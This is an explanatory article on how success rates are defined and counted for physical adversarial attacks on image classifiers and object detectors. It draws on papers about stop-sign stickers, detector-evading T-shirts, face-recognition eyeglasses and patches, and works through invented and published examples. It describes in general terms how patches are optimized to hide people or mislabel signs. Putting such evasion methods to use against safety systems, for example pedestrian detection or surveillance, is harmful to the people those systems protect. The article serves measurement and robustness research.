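# How success is measured in physical attacks on image classifiers and object detectors

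## What classifiers and detectors output, and how an output is scored

A physical adversarial attack alters an object in the real world, for example with a printed patch, sticker, poster or garment, so that a computer vision model misreads camera images of it. The attacker changes only the object, not the model or the image file. This makes the attack harder, because the altered object has to keep its effect under different cameras, resolutions, lighting, distances and angles (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019, *Making an Invisibility Cloak*). Researchers usually report an attack's strength as one percentage, the attack success rate. Two papers that both report 80% may have counted different things, partly because the attacked models can produce different kinds of output and the papers can use different rules for marking an output right or wrong.

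In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign, and a model that classifies photos of road signs labeled it Speed Limit 45. An optimization program had adjusted the stickers to push the model toward that label, averaging over photographs from many distances and angles and over artificially cropped and brightened copies. A mask kept the changes on the surface of the sign, and a penalty discouraged colors that a printer cannot reproduce.

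Clothing is harder, because it folds as the wearer walks, which distorts the print. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a shirt to make a person detector miss its wearer. They filmed someone in a T-shirt with a checkerboard print, measured how the squares shifted from frame to frame, and applied the same distortions to their pattern while optimizing it. Their sample frames show two people side by side, one of them wearing the finished shirt.

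A paper can have "physical" in its title without testing any printed objects. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) optimized patches for the middle of a person's body, with random rotations, brightness changes and a printability penalty, but tested them by pasting them into image files. They state that "physical" refers to the threat, not to how they ran the evaluation. A digital test of this kind leaves out the effects of printing, fabric and the camera.

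### One label or many boxes

The sign stickers and the T-shirt target two different kinds of model. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier, which takes an image and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score, called the top-1 label. If a classifier gives a photo of a stop sign 0.48 for "stop", 0.41 for "speed limit 45" and spreads the remaining 0.11 over other signs, the top-1 label is "stop". If stickers move the two leading scores to 0.43 and 0.46, the top-1 label is wrong, although each score has changed by only 0.05. A classifier always picks a class from its list, so it cannot report an empty scene unless the list includes a class for "none of these".

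The classifiers in that experiment also don't have to find the sign, because they take images that an earlier step has already cropped to the sign and resized. They still misclassify some clean images. The one that Eykholt and colleagues trained on American signs reached 91% accuracy on its own test set.

A detector identifies and locates the objects in an image. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its raw output as a long list of candidate boxes. Each candidate has a center point, a width, a height, a probability that the box contains any object ("objectness"), and a probability for every class. Some detectors omit objectness and give only one score per class. In both cases, the user gets a class and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each final box.

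A detector's raw list contains far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the scene. YOLO26, a current model in the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors, produces 8,400 candidates for a 640×640-pixel image, according to documentation from its developer, Ultralytics. Two filters shorten the list. The first, the confidence threshold, discards every box whose score falls below a set value. The default in the Ultralytics software is 0.25, and users can change it.

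The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the most confident box, deletes the less confident boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next most confident box that remains. Suppose four "person" boxes pass the threshold. Three surround one pedestrian, with confidences of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.60, and the fourth surrounds another pedestrian across the street, with a confidence of 0.70. NMS keeps the 0.91 box, deletes the 0.88 and 0.60 boxes, and then keeps the 0.70 box, which leaves one box for each pedestrian.

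If a patch lowers only the score of the 0.91 box, NMS keeps the 0.88 box instead and the pedestrian is still detected. Wu and colleagues give this as the main reason detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, since hiding an object requires suppressing every candidate box that overlaps it, and there may be hundreds or thousands. Their training objective therefore sums a penalty over all candidates whose scores are not yet safely low. Xu and colleagues instead minimize the highest "person" score in the frame, switching to another box when its score becomes the highest.

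An attack that works on a classifier may not work on a detector. Wu and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues ran the altered sign images of Eykholt and colleagues through two popular detectors, which still recognized the signs reliably. Detectors can also be fooled, and Eykholt's group later extended its method to a YOLO detector. But a success rate measured on a classifier is weak evidence of how an attack would affect a car that uses a detector.

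Some current models do not use both filters. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that DETR-type detectors, which use the transformer architecture, predict a set of boxes directly and need no NMS. YOLO26 can run with or without NMS, and sources differ on the default. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists the NMS-free setting, with at most 300 boxes per image, as the default, while the company's current documentation makes NMS the default and the NMS-free setting an option. A paper that reports an attack on YOLO26 should therefore state which setting it used. Vision-language models answer a written request such as "find the person" with the coordinates of a box. The ones that Liang and colleagues tested return no confidence score, so a confidence threshold cannot be applied to their output.

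### Matching boxes to objects

To score a detector, someone first has to mark where the objects really are. The rectangle that the testers accept as the true position of an object is its ground-truth box. A predicted box almost never coincides with it exactly, so the testers need a measure of how close is close enough. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area that the two boxes share) / (area that the two boxes cover together)

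Suppose a pedestrian's ground-truth box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so the IoU is 16,000 / 24,000 = 0.67. If the predicted box is 40 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.43, even though it still covers 60% of the ground-truth box.

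The IoU threshold is the overlap that a box needs to count as a correct detection. The common choice is 0.5, the value in the PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly image recognition competition that ended in 2012. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, require the overlap to exceed 50%, while Liang and colleagues accept 0.5 itself. The two rules differ only when the IoU is exactly 0.5, as when a box covers exactly the upper half of the pedestrian. A more common confusion is between the IoU threshold and the overlap setting in NMS, which is also 0.5 by default in the Ultralytics software. NMS applies its setting to the overlap between predicted boxes to decide which ones the detector outputs. Only the testers use the IoU threshold, when they compare a predicted box with the ground truth.

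The PASCAL VOC procedure goes through the predicted boxes in order of confidence, highest first. A box is a true positive if it overlaps enough with a ground-truth box of the same class that has not already been matched. Any other box is a false positive, including duplicates, so five boxes on one car count as one true positive and four false positives. A ground-truth object that no box matches is a false negative, or missed object.

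Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. Suppose a detector returns five "person" boxes for an image of a street with four pedestrians. Three boxes correctly surround three different people, one is a second box on a person already matched, and one surrounds a mailbox. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, because one pedestrian has no box.

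A badly placed box counts as two errors. If a detector's only box on a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.43, below the threshold for a match, the box is a false positive and the pedestrian is a missed object, even though a person looking at the screen would see the box roughly on the pedestrian.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Raising it removes boxes, so recall can only fall or stay level, while precision usually rises because low-confidence boxes are more often wrong. Average precision summarizes precision and recall over the whole ranked list of boxes, so it doesn't require choosing one threshold. Classifiers can be scored more simply, by accuracy, which is the share of images given the right label. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation of a software library for testing models under attack, recommends this measure.

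### Wrong label, hiding, appearing

An attack on a classifier can only make it output a wrong label. Eykholt and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it outputs the label the attacker chose in advance. For example, a targeted attack meant to make the model label a stop sign "speed limit 45" fails if the model labels it "yield".

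Detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, in which the detector fails to recognize an object that is there, from appearing attacks, in which it mistakes the attacker's printed pattern for an object the attacker chose. They explain that an object disappears from the output if either its box confidence or its class probability drops below the threshold, even if the other stays high. Chow and colleagues call much the same two effects vanishing and fabrication, and add mislabeling, in which the boxes stay in place and only the class changes, for example from stop sign to umbrella.

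The categories overlap. If a detector puts a perfect box on a stop sign but labels it "speed limit", the result is a missed object for the class "stop sign" and a false positive for the class "speed limit". Researchers could correctly count this as either a wrong label or hiding.

Misplaced boxes cause a similar problem. Liang and colleagues count a patch as successful when no predicted box overlaps the wearer by at least 0.5. They then sort the successes by whether the model returned no box, a box around the patch itself, or a box on neither the patch nor the person. They argue that the last two are potentially more dangerous than the first, because the software that receives the output gets a well-formed box with no sign of an error. This is a reasonable argument for a robot that acts on the box, but for someone trying to slip past a guard who watches a monitor, a box in roughly the right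 place may be as bad as a correct one.

### Ten frames, invented

A short video, invented for this example, shows all of these complications. A car drives toward a pedestrian wearing a printed patch meant to hide them from the detector, and the camera records ten frames, with frame 1 the farthest away and frame 10 the nearest. The pedestrian is the only person in view, so every frame has one ground-truth box. The car then repeats the approach as a control run, with a blank sheet of the same size in place of the patch, because covering part of a body with anything, even a plain gray square, can make a detector miss the person.

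The table gives the best "person" box in each frame, before any confidence threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the detector proposes no other "person" box. Published tests similarly reduce the output to one box per person. For example, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), on clothing that hides people from heat cameras, uses the highest-scoring box with an IoU above 0.5 as the detection result, subject to a score threshold of 0.7.

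| Frame | Patch: confidence | Patch: IoU | Blank sheet: confidence | Blank sheet: IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (farthest) | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
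| 9 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 10 (nearest) | no box | no box | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The patch clearly affects the detector. From frame 3 onward, the detector returns a confident, well-placed box in every frame with the blank sheet. With the patch, the box has lower confidence or overlaps the pedestrian poorly, and in frame 10 there is no box. In frames 1 and 2, however, the detector gives the pedestrian very low confidence in both runs, slightly lower with the blank sheet than with the patch. In frames 5 to 7 of the patch run, it returns a box with middling confidence in the wrong place. In frame 8, well into the approach, it finds the pedestrian despite the patch, with a confidence of 0.75 and good overlap. These outputs alone don't settle whether the attack succeeded, or how often.

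## Counting wrong labels: success against classifiers

A classifier gives one top-1 label per image, so the simplest way to measure an attack on it is to photograph the altered object many times and count the wrong labels. The tester needs the object's true label, which is clear for a stop sign, but no ground-truth boxes, IoU threshold or confidence threshold. Anyone who has the photographs and the model can repeat the count.

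Untargeted and targeted attacks still need separate counts. For a set of photographs of the altered object:

Untargeted success rate = (photographs whose top-1 label is not the true label) / (all photographs)

Targeted success rate = (photographs whose top-1 label is the one the attacker chose) / (all photographs)

Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier read "speed limit 45", and a tester takes ten photographs of the sign. The classifier labels three "speed limit 45", four "yield" or another wrong sign, and three "stop". The untargeted rate is (3 + 4) / 10 = 70% and the targeted rate is 3 / 10 = 30%. The targeted rate can never be higher than the untargeted rate, since the attacker's label is itself a wrong label. Both rates are needed to show that the classifier misread the sign in most of the photographs but gave the attacker's label in only three.

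The ten video frames of the pedestrian in the previous section can't be scored this way. The outputs listed there are "person" boxes or no box, so there are no wrong labels to count.

### Dodging, impersonation and near misses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition, a classification task with one class per known person. They printed colorful patterns on glossy paper, fixed them to the front of ordinary eyeglasses, and photographed three team members wearing the glasses, 30 to 50 times per session. In a dodging attack, a photograph counts as a success if the most probable identity is anyone but the wearer. In an impersonation attack, the most probable identity has to be one specific other person, whom the researchers picked at random. Their follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), equates dodging with untargeted attacks and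 impersonation with targeted ones.

Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the wearer and the model, and impersonation in 16% to 100%. Against a model trained to recognize 143 people, one wearer passed as John Malkovich in every photograph, while another passed as Colin Powell in only 16%, although she dodged the same model every time. Dodging and impersonation used glasses with different patterns, so the two rates come from separate attacks and separate photographs.

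Sharif and colleagues also rescored the impersonations, accepting a match only above a minimum probability, as a cautious security system might. For a model that was trained to recognize ten people, they set the minimum at 0.85. One wearer's success rate fell from 88% to 48%, another's from 88% to 75%, and the third's from 16% to zero.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, sorted a single set of photographs by whether a classifier gave the attacker's label, another wrong label or the correct label. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make the classifier see a rifle, and a baseball meant to be labeled an espresso. The classifier had learned its labels from ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. Their measure, "adversariality", is the probability that the classifier outputs the attacker's label when the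 viewpoint varies at random. They estimated it by walking around each printed object and taking 100 photographs. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16, and labeled it a turtle in 2. For the baseball, the counts were 59, 31 and 10.

The targeted rates are therefore 82% for the turtle and 59% for the baseball, and the untargeted rates are 98% and 90%. The turtle attack looks much stronger by the targeted rate but only slightly stronger by the untargeted rate. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labeled "coffee" or "bakery". A strict targeted count treats "assault rifle" as a failure, which makes little sense if the attacker wanted to set off a weapons alarm.

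Counting confusions between similar classes inflates the untargeted success rate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that, because ImageNet has so many classes, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Athalye and colleagues avoided counting such errors by accepting any of ImageNet's five turtle classes as correct.

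### How much of an attack survives printing

Kurakin and colleagues counted in the opposite direction. They started with attacks on image files and measured how many of the successful ones stopped working on paper. They changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs slightly, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels in the strongest version, and printed the results on an office printer. Then they photographed the sheets with a phone and used QR codes in the corners to crop out the images automatically. Their destruction rate is:

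d = (images the classifier gets right when clean, wrong after the digital change, and right again after printing and photographing) / (images it gets right when clean and wrong after the digital change)

The destruction rate is the share of successful attacks that stop working once the images are printed and photographed, so a low rate is good for the attacker. On 102 randomly chosen images, the simplest attack, which changes all pixels in a single step, had a destruction rate of 12.5%. It therefore still worked on 87.5% of the images on which it had originally worked. But the classifier mislabeled only 64% of all the attacked images in the photographs, since the attack had already failed on some of them before printing. A paper could correctly report either 87.5% or 64% as its success rate.

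The destruction rate helps separate the effects of the printer and camera from those of the optimization. Another attack in the same paper pushes each image toward the label that the classifier considers least likely, for example from "dog" toward "airplane". This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1% on the image files, but accuracy was 60% on photographs of the prints, and the destruction rate was 72%. An image counts as a survivor if it has any wrong label after printing, so the other 28% may not have kept the label that the attacker wanted.

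### Patch size and viewing position

A success rate also depends on how much of the image the attacker may cover. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a sticker that makes a classifier output "toaster" when it lies anywhere in the scene, next to the real objects. They plot the targeted success rate against the patch's share of the image. For each size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 random test images and counted how many the classifier labeled "toaster". They also tested a picture of a real toaster, which got the label less often than the patch. This comparison matters because a photograph with a toaster in it arguably deserves the label.

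Those tests were all digital. For the physical world, Brown and colleagues give a demonstration but no success rate. The classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also tried the sticker on a phone app whose model they had not designed it for, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

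The size of the eyeglass frames also mattered. One of the three wearers never dodged the ten-person model with frames that covered about 6% of the image. With larger frames covering 10%, he succeeded in 80% of the photographs.

For the road-sign stickers, Eykholt and colleagues varied the camera's position. They photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side, and took a photograph of the clean sign from the same positions. Their method is known as RP2, for Robust Physical Perturbations, and their formula for success is:

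Targeted success rate = (views in which the altered sign gets the attacker's label and the clean sign gets its true label) / (views in which the clean sign gets its true label)

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, not just one the attacker chose. If the classifier can't read the clean sign from 40 feet, that view is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the success rate, so the attacker gets no credit for errors caused by distance alone. This rule excluded no views for the American sign classifier, which read the clean sign correctly from every position.

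The graffiti-like stickers made that classifier label a stop sign "speed limit 45" in 67% of views, and a second design, resembling abstract art, did so in 100%. The researchers then filmed the second design from a moving car and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. It gave the target label in 84.8% of those frames. A similar design for a classifier trained mostly on German signs had a success rate of 80% in the stationary test and 87.5% from the car.

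### The same photographs, recounted

Eykholt and colleagues list the two highest-scoring labels for every stationary photograph, so a reader can recount their results under other rules. In each row of the table, the first percentage is their published targeted rate, and the other two are recounts from those lists.

| Altered object | Photographs | Attacker's label ranked first | Any wrong label ranked first | True label not in the top two |
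| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign, full-size poster (American signs) | 15 | 15 (100%) | 15 (100%) | 7 (47%) |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers (American signs) | 15 | 10 (67%) | 11 (73%) | 1 (7%) |
| Stop sign, abstract-art stickers (American signs) | 15 | 15 (100%) | 15 (100%) | 2 (13%) |
| Stop sign, abstract-art stickers (German signs) | 15 | 12 (80%) | 13 (87%) | 11 (73%) |
| Right-turn sign, altered arrow (American signs) | 15 | 11 (73%) | 15 (100%) | 13 (87%) |
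| Microwave, sticker | 10 | 9 (90%) | 9 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| Coffee mug, sticker | 14 | 10 (71%) | 14 (100%) | 13 (93%) |

The choice of rule can change which sticker ranks higher. The microwave sticker, meant to produce "phone", has a higher targeted rate than the mug sticker, meant to produce "cash machine". The mug sticker has the higher untargeted rate, because the classifier labeled the mug a pitcher whenever it did not label it a cash machine. Under the last rule, the mug sticker succeeds in 93% of photographs and the microwave sticker in none, because "microwave" was always one of the classifier's top two labels.

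The last column uses top-k scoring, which counts a classifier as right if the true label is among its k highest-scoring labels. ImageNet researchers often report top-5 results alongside top-1 results because a photograph may contain several objects or fit several similar classes. An untargeted attack is harder under top-5 than under top-1 because it has to push the true label out of the first five places.

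The top-1 and top-5 rules sometimes give very different success rates. In one test, Kurakin and colleagues used images chosen because the attack had worked on the digital files with high confidence. With pixel changes of at most 4 levels, the classifier mislabeled 68% of the photographed prints by the top-1 rule and 9% by the top-5 rule. In the randomly chosen set with changes of up to 16 levels, the rates were 64% and 32%.

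For a targeted attack, top-k scoring instead raises the success rate if the tester counts a success whenever the attacker's label is among the first k. "Speed limit 45" is one of the top two labels in 12 of the 15 graffiti photographs, so top-2 scoring would raise the targeted rate from 67% to 80%. A car that acts on one label per sign should be scored by top-1, and there is little reason to use top-5 when there are few classes. The American-sign classifier has only 17, so five guesses would cover almost a third of them.

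### Which label, out of how many

The number of classes also changes what a success rate means. A classifier that picks one of 17 signs at random gives a wrong label 94% of the time and any particular wrong label 6% of the time. With 1,000 classes, these figures are 99.9% and 0.1%. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the targeted and untargeted rates are the same. With many classes, any damage that makes the predictions random therefore produces a high untargeted rate, while a high targeted rate is hard to get by accident.

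A longer list may also make a given target harder to reach. In digital tests with the eyeglasses, Sharif and colleagues succeeded at every impersonation against models trained to recognize 10 and 143 people, but at only 92% against one trained to recognize 2,622. They suspect that in the larger model, other people's faces lie "between" the attacker and the target, so the altered image is classified as one of them first. Dodging worked every time against all three models.

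The choice of target seems to matter more than the length of the class list. The Malkovich and Powell results, 100% and 16%, came from the same model, though with different wearers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which covers digital attacks, averages success rates computed separately for each target class, and reports that some targets need more change than others to reach the same success rate. A physical test rarely covers more than one or two targets per object. Choosing them at random, as the teams behind the glasses and the turtle did, prevents researchers from selecting an easy one, but with so few targets the result still depends on luck.

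Targets also differ in their consequences. A car that reads a stop sign as "yield" would probably still slow down and give way to crossing traffic, while one that reads it as "speed limit 45" might drive straight through. In the graffiti test, the only wrong label that was not the attacker's target was "yield", from 5 feet away at 45 degrees. The untargeted rate gives that photograph the same weight as each of the ten "speed limit 45" readings. The targeted rate excludes it, which is better if the concern is a car that doesn't stop. If the concern is any misread sign, the untargeted rate is the right one, as Eykholt and colleagues argue when they report both.

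### The cropped and centered sign

The main objection to all of these rates is that a car's camera does not produce neatly cropped, centered images of signs. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every photograph by hand to match the clean images used to design the stickers. When they later tested the abstract-art stickers with partly random crops that only guaranteed most of the sign was in the picture, the targeted rate fell from 100% to 70% for the American-sign classifier and from 80% to 60% for the German one. The classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The researchers give no matching figure for loosely cropped clean signs, so some of those errors may be due to the cropping.

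Distance raises a similar problem. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) uses the destruction rate to argue that moving the camera disrupts most attacks. The paper is part of a dispute over whether road-sign attacks on classifiers work on detectors at all.

The usual defense of testing a classifier alone is that it isolates one kind of failure. The tester has already found the sign and cut it out, so a wrong label must be a recognition error. Many road-sign systems work in stages, with one step that locates and crops the sign and another that classifies it. For such a system, the attack's success rate against the classifier is the chance of a wrong label given that the first step found the sign. If the first step finds a stickered sign in 90% of frames and the classifier mislabels 80% of the crops, the system outputs a wrong label in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of frames.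 An engineer could not tell from the 72% alone which step to fix.

This reply works for systems that have a separate classification step. It is strongest for a system like a door that opens by face recognition, where people stand still at a fixed distance and look into the camera, roughly as in the eyeglass experiments. It does not apply to a car whose detector finds and labels signs in one pass.

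### How recent papers define the rate

The basic definition has changed little. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, defines the attack success rate for classifiers as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the number of all adversarial examples, with a targeted and an untargeted version. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines both versions over all test inputs and also reports results for the subset that every system under comparison got right before the attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested digitally whether attacks designed against one model also fool another. They warn that with large pixel changes, a high untargeted rate may only show that the image is badly damaged, and they use targeted attacks as one check. When they kept the pixel changes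 small, most attacks had a targeted rate of nearly 0%.

The names of these measures vary more than their formulas. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), which simulates reflectors placed around military vehicles to fool radar image classifiers, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" for the same measure. Its formula is untargeted and, like the one for RP2, includes only images that the classifier labels correctly without the attack. Averaging the rates for each type of vehicle gives 69.1% in the main test. "Error rate" would normally also include the model's ordinary mistakes, but the difference is tiny here because the classifier is 99.6% accurate.

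Tests with real objects now often break the result down by viewing position. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which tests patches along the edges of traffic signs, first confirms that all four of its models read every clean photograph correctly. It reports a success rate of close to 80% against the model the researchers had full access to, with lower rates at longer distances. For failed attempts, it also gives the drop in the model's confidence, which distinguishes attacks that nearly worked from those that had no effect. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), which tests an infrared display placed in front of signs at distances from 5 to 20 meters, gives the success rate together with the most common wrong label. Including that label is a simple way to show readers whether the misreadings would be dangerous.

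Two other recent papers are harder to compare with the rest. *IAP* (2025), which studies patches designed to go unnoticed by people, uses target labels for its digital attacks but an untargeted setting for its physical test on five kinds of objects. Because the goal changed, the gap between its digital and physical results can't be attributed to printing alone. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the classifier's accuracy under an RP2 attack but no success rate. The researchers put two printed bars on a real "speed limit 35" sign, photographed it from four distances, and ran each photograph through four models. The ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases and the defended ones in 12 of 16. These figures correspond to untargeted success rates of 62.5% and 25%, but they don't give a targeted rate. The size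 of the improvement is also very uncertain because all 16 cases come from the same four photographs.

The most thorough of the recent physical tests is in *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026). The paper defines targeted and untargeted success separately, and for untargeted attacks it subtracts the share of clean images that the model gets wrong anyway. Yuan and Zhang attached printed targeted patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. The overall success rate was 45%. Within a meter of the object, it was 63% for photographs taken nearly head-on and 0.2% for those taken from more than 45 degrees to the side. At one to three meters, however, the same steep angles gave the highest rate in the test, 67%. Because the 45% is an average over these conditions, a different mix of camera positions would have given a different overall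 rate for the same patches.

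## Counting objects missed at a fixed confidence threshold

The most direct way to measure a hiding attack is to set the confidence threshold once, run the detector as its owner would, and count the objects left without a correct box. Counting wrong labels instead would miss most of the attack's effect.

The case for this count is that a working system runs at one threshold, which Chow and colleagues describe as a setting that the system's owner chooses. In a car, the braking software never receives boxes below that threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a patch that lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.90 to 0.40 keeps the pedestrian's box from reaching the software, while one that lowers it only to 0.55 and leaves the box in place does not affect braking. Average precision would reflect both patches, because it also covers thresholds at which nobody would run the system.

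The resulting measure is the hiding rate:

Hiding rate = (ground-truth objects without a correct box) / (all ground-truth objects) = 1 − recall

A box counts as correct if it is a true positive at the chosen confidence and IoU thresholds. In the invented ten-frame approach, with both thresholds at 0.5, only frame 8 has a correct box. The boxes in frames 1 to 4 and frame 9 fall below the confidence threshold. Those in frames 5 to 7 pass it, but their IoU with the pedestrian is below 0.5. Frame 10 has no box. The detector misses the pedestrian in nine of the ten frames, so recall is 10% and the hiding rate is 90%.

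A hiding rate means little without its thresholds. The default confidence threshold is 0.25 in YOLOv2, 0.5 in Google's TensorFlow Object Detection API, and 0.8 in one public version of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. The same patch can have a very different hiding rate at each of these settings.

### Vanished, fabricated and mislabeled objects

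The hiding rate covers only one way for a detector to fail. Chow and colleagues define a separate success rate for each of the three effects they distinguish:

Vanishing rate = (objects detected in the clean images that no box covers after the attack) / (objects detected in the clean images)

Fabrication rate = (images with more boxes after the attack than before) / (all images)

Mislabeling rate = (objects detected in the clean images that now have a box with the attacker's label) / (objects detected in the clean images)

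For vanishing and mislabeling, a box counts as covering an object if its IoU with the box from the clean image reaches a set threshold. Suppose a detector finds 200 objects in 100 clean images. After an attack, 120 of them have no box, 30 have a box with the attacker's label, and 40 images contain more boxes than before. The vanishing rate is 120/200 = 60%, the mislabeling rate is 30/200 = 15%, and the fabrication rate is 40/100 = 40%. The fabrication rate is a share of images and the other two are shares of objects, so the three can't be meaningfully added.

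The vanishing rate differs from the hiding rate in two ways. It starts from what the detector found in the clean images, so it leaves out objects the detector always misses. It also ignores the class of the new box, so a stop sign that the detector relabels "umbrella" does not count as vanished, although it counts as missed in the recall for stop signs. Chow and colleagues also compute a misdetection rate, which counts a box in the right place with any wrong label. In their digital tests, when the attacker's target was the label the detector considered least likely, the mislabeling rate was below 80% but the misdetection rate was close to 100%.

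The fabrication rate is cruder because it checks only whether the total number of boxes in an image rises. If an attack hides two of four pedestrians and adds two who do not exist, the total stays at four and the image does not count as a fabrication. An image with one extra box counts as much as an image with fifty.

Definitions also change as researchers borrow them. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the vanishing formula but describes its denominator as the ground-truth objects. Under that description, a person the detector already missed in the clean image counts as a success for the patch. The paper reports a rate of 93.68% against YOLOv3 in a digital test, and a reader who assumed the original definition would misunderstand what that figure includes.

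Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, tested patches in images from a driving simulator, with confidence and IoU thresholds of 0.5. They sorted the real objects into correctly detected, mislabeled and missed, with shares that add up to 100%, and counted false boxes separately, as a number per image. With the patch, the share of missed objects went only from 43.72% to 44.89%, but the number of false boxes per image rose from 0.81 to 7.2. Reporting only the hiding rate would have made the patch seem to do almost nothing.

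The share of missed objects and the number of false boxes each describe only part of an attack's effect, and some recent work reports both. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tested patches digitally on radar images of ships. Their patch raised the share of missed ships from 4.0% to 41.3% and the number of false boxes per image from 0.043 to 1.021.

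### The 2017 stop-sign dispute

An early argument between two research groups centered on what counts as success. In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered pictures of stop signs with three standard methods to fool a YOLO detector, printed them on ordinary paper, and photographed the printouts from 0.5 and 1.5 meters.

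One method, which changes the image in many small steps, worked at close range. At 0.5 meters, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered prints. At 1.5 meters it detected 27% and 28%, so the attack no longer had any clear effect. The raw hiding rate, which is the share of altered signs missed, still rises from 71% to 73% because the detector had trouble with small signs whether or not they were altered.

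The Illinois group also mounted a camera on a car's windshield and drove toward larger printed signs. In one run, YOLO labeled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over its most recent frames, so an attack that works only at certain distances would not be dangerous. By this standard, an attacker has to fool the detector in most frames of an approach.

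Two weeks later, on July 27, Eykholt and colleagues posted the first version of their stop-sign paper, which reported high success rates against classifiers that took images already cropped to the sign.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's images and videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs "about as well as" the real ones. YOLO did even better on full-resolution videos that the RP2 team sent later. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rate or confidence threshold, and wrote that the effect was so strong that "there is no point in significance testing".

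They suggested several reasons for the difference. Cropping each photograph closely to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. The classifiers took images of only 32×32 pixels, while each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64×64, so an attacker may need to change fewer pixels to confuse a classifier. A detector also places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position within the box each time.

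Both results were correct because the two groups measured different things. The RP2 team counted crops that the classifier labeled "speed limit 45", while the Illinois group counted signs that still had a "stop sign" box. The Illinois group's detectors could not have output "speed limit 45" because their classes came from COCO, a large photo collection whose 80 classes include stop signs but not speed limit signs. Shepherd's later blog post, *Three Paper Thursday*, summarized the October result as a targeted success rate of zero, which is true, but any sign would have scored zero with those detectors.

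A member of the RP2 team replied under the post that the team had never claimed to fool detectors and that there was no reason to expect the attack to work on them, citing the words "Visual Classification" in the paper's title. The title was broader in 2017, when the team cited the paper as being about "machine learning models". But the Illinois group had acknowledged that the paper never used the word "detector", and that treating the cropped image as a stand-in for a detector's box was its own interpretation.

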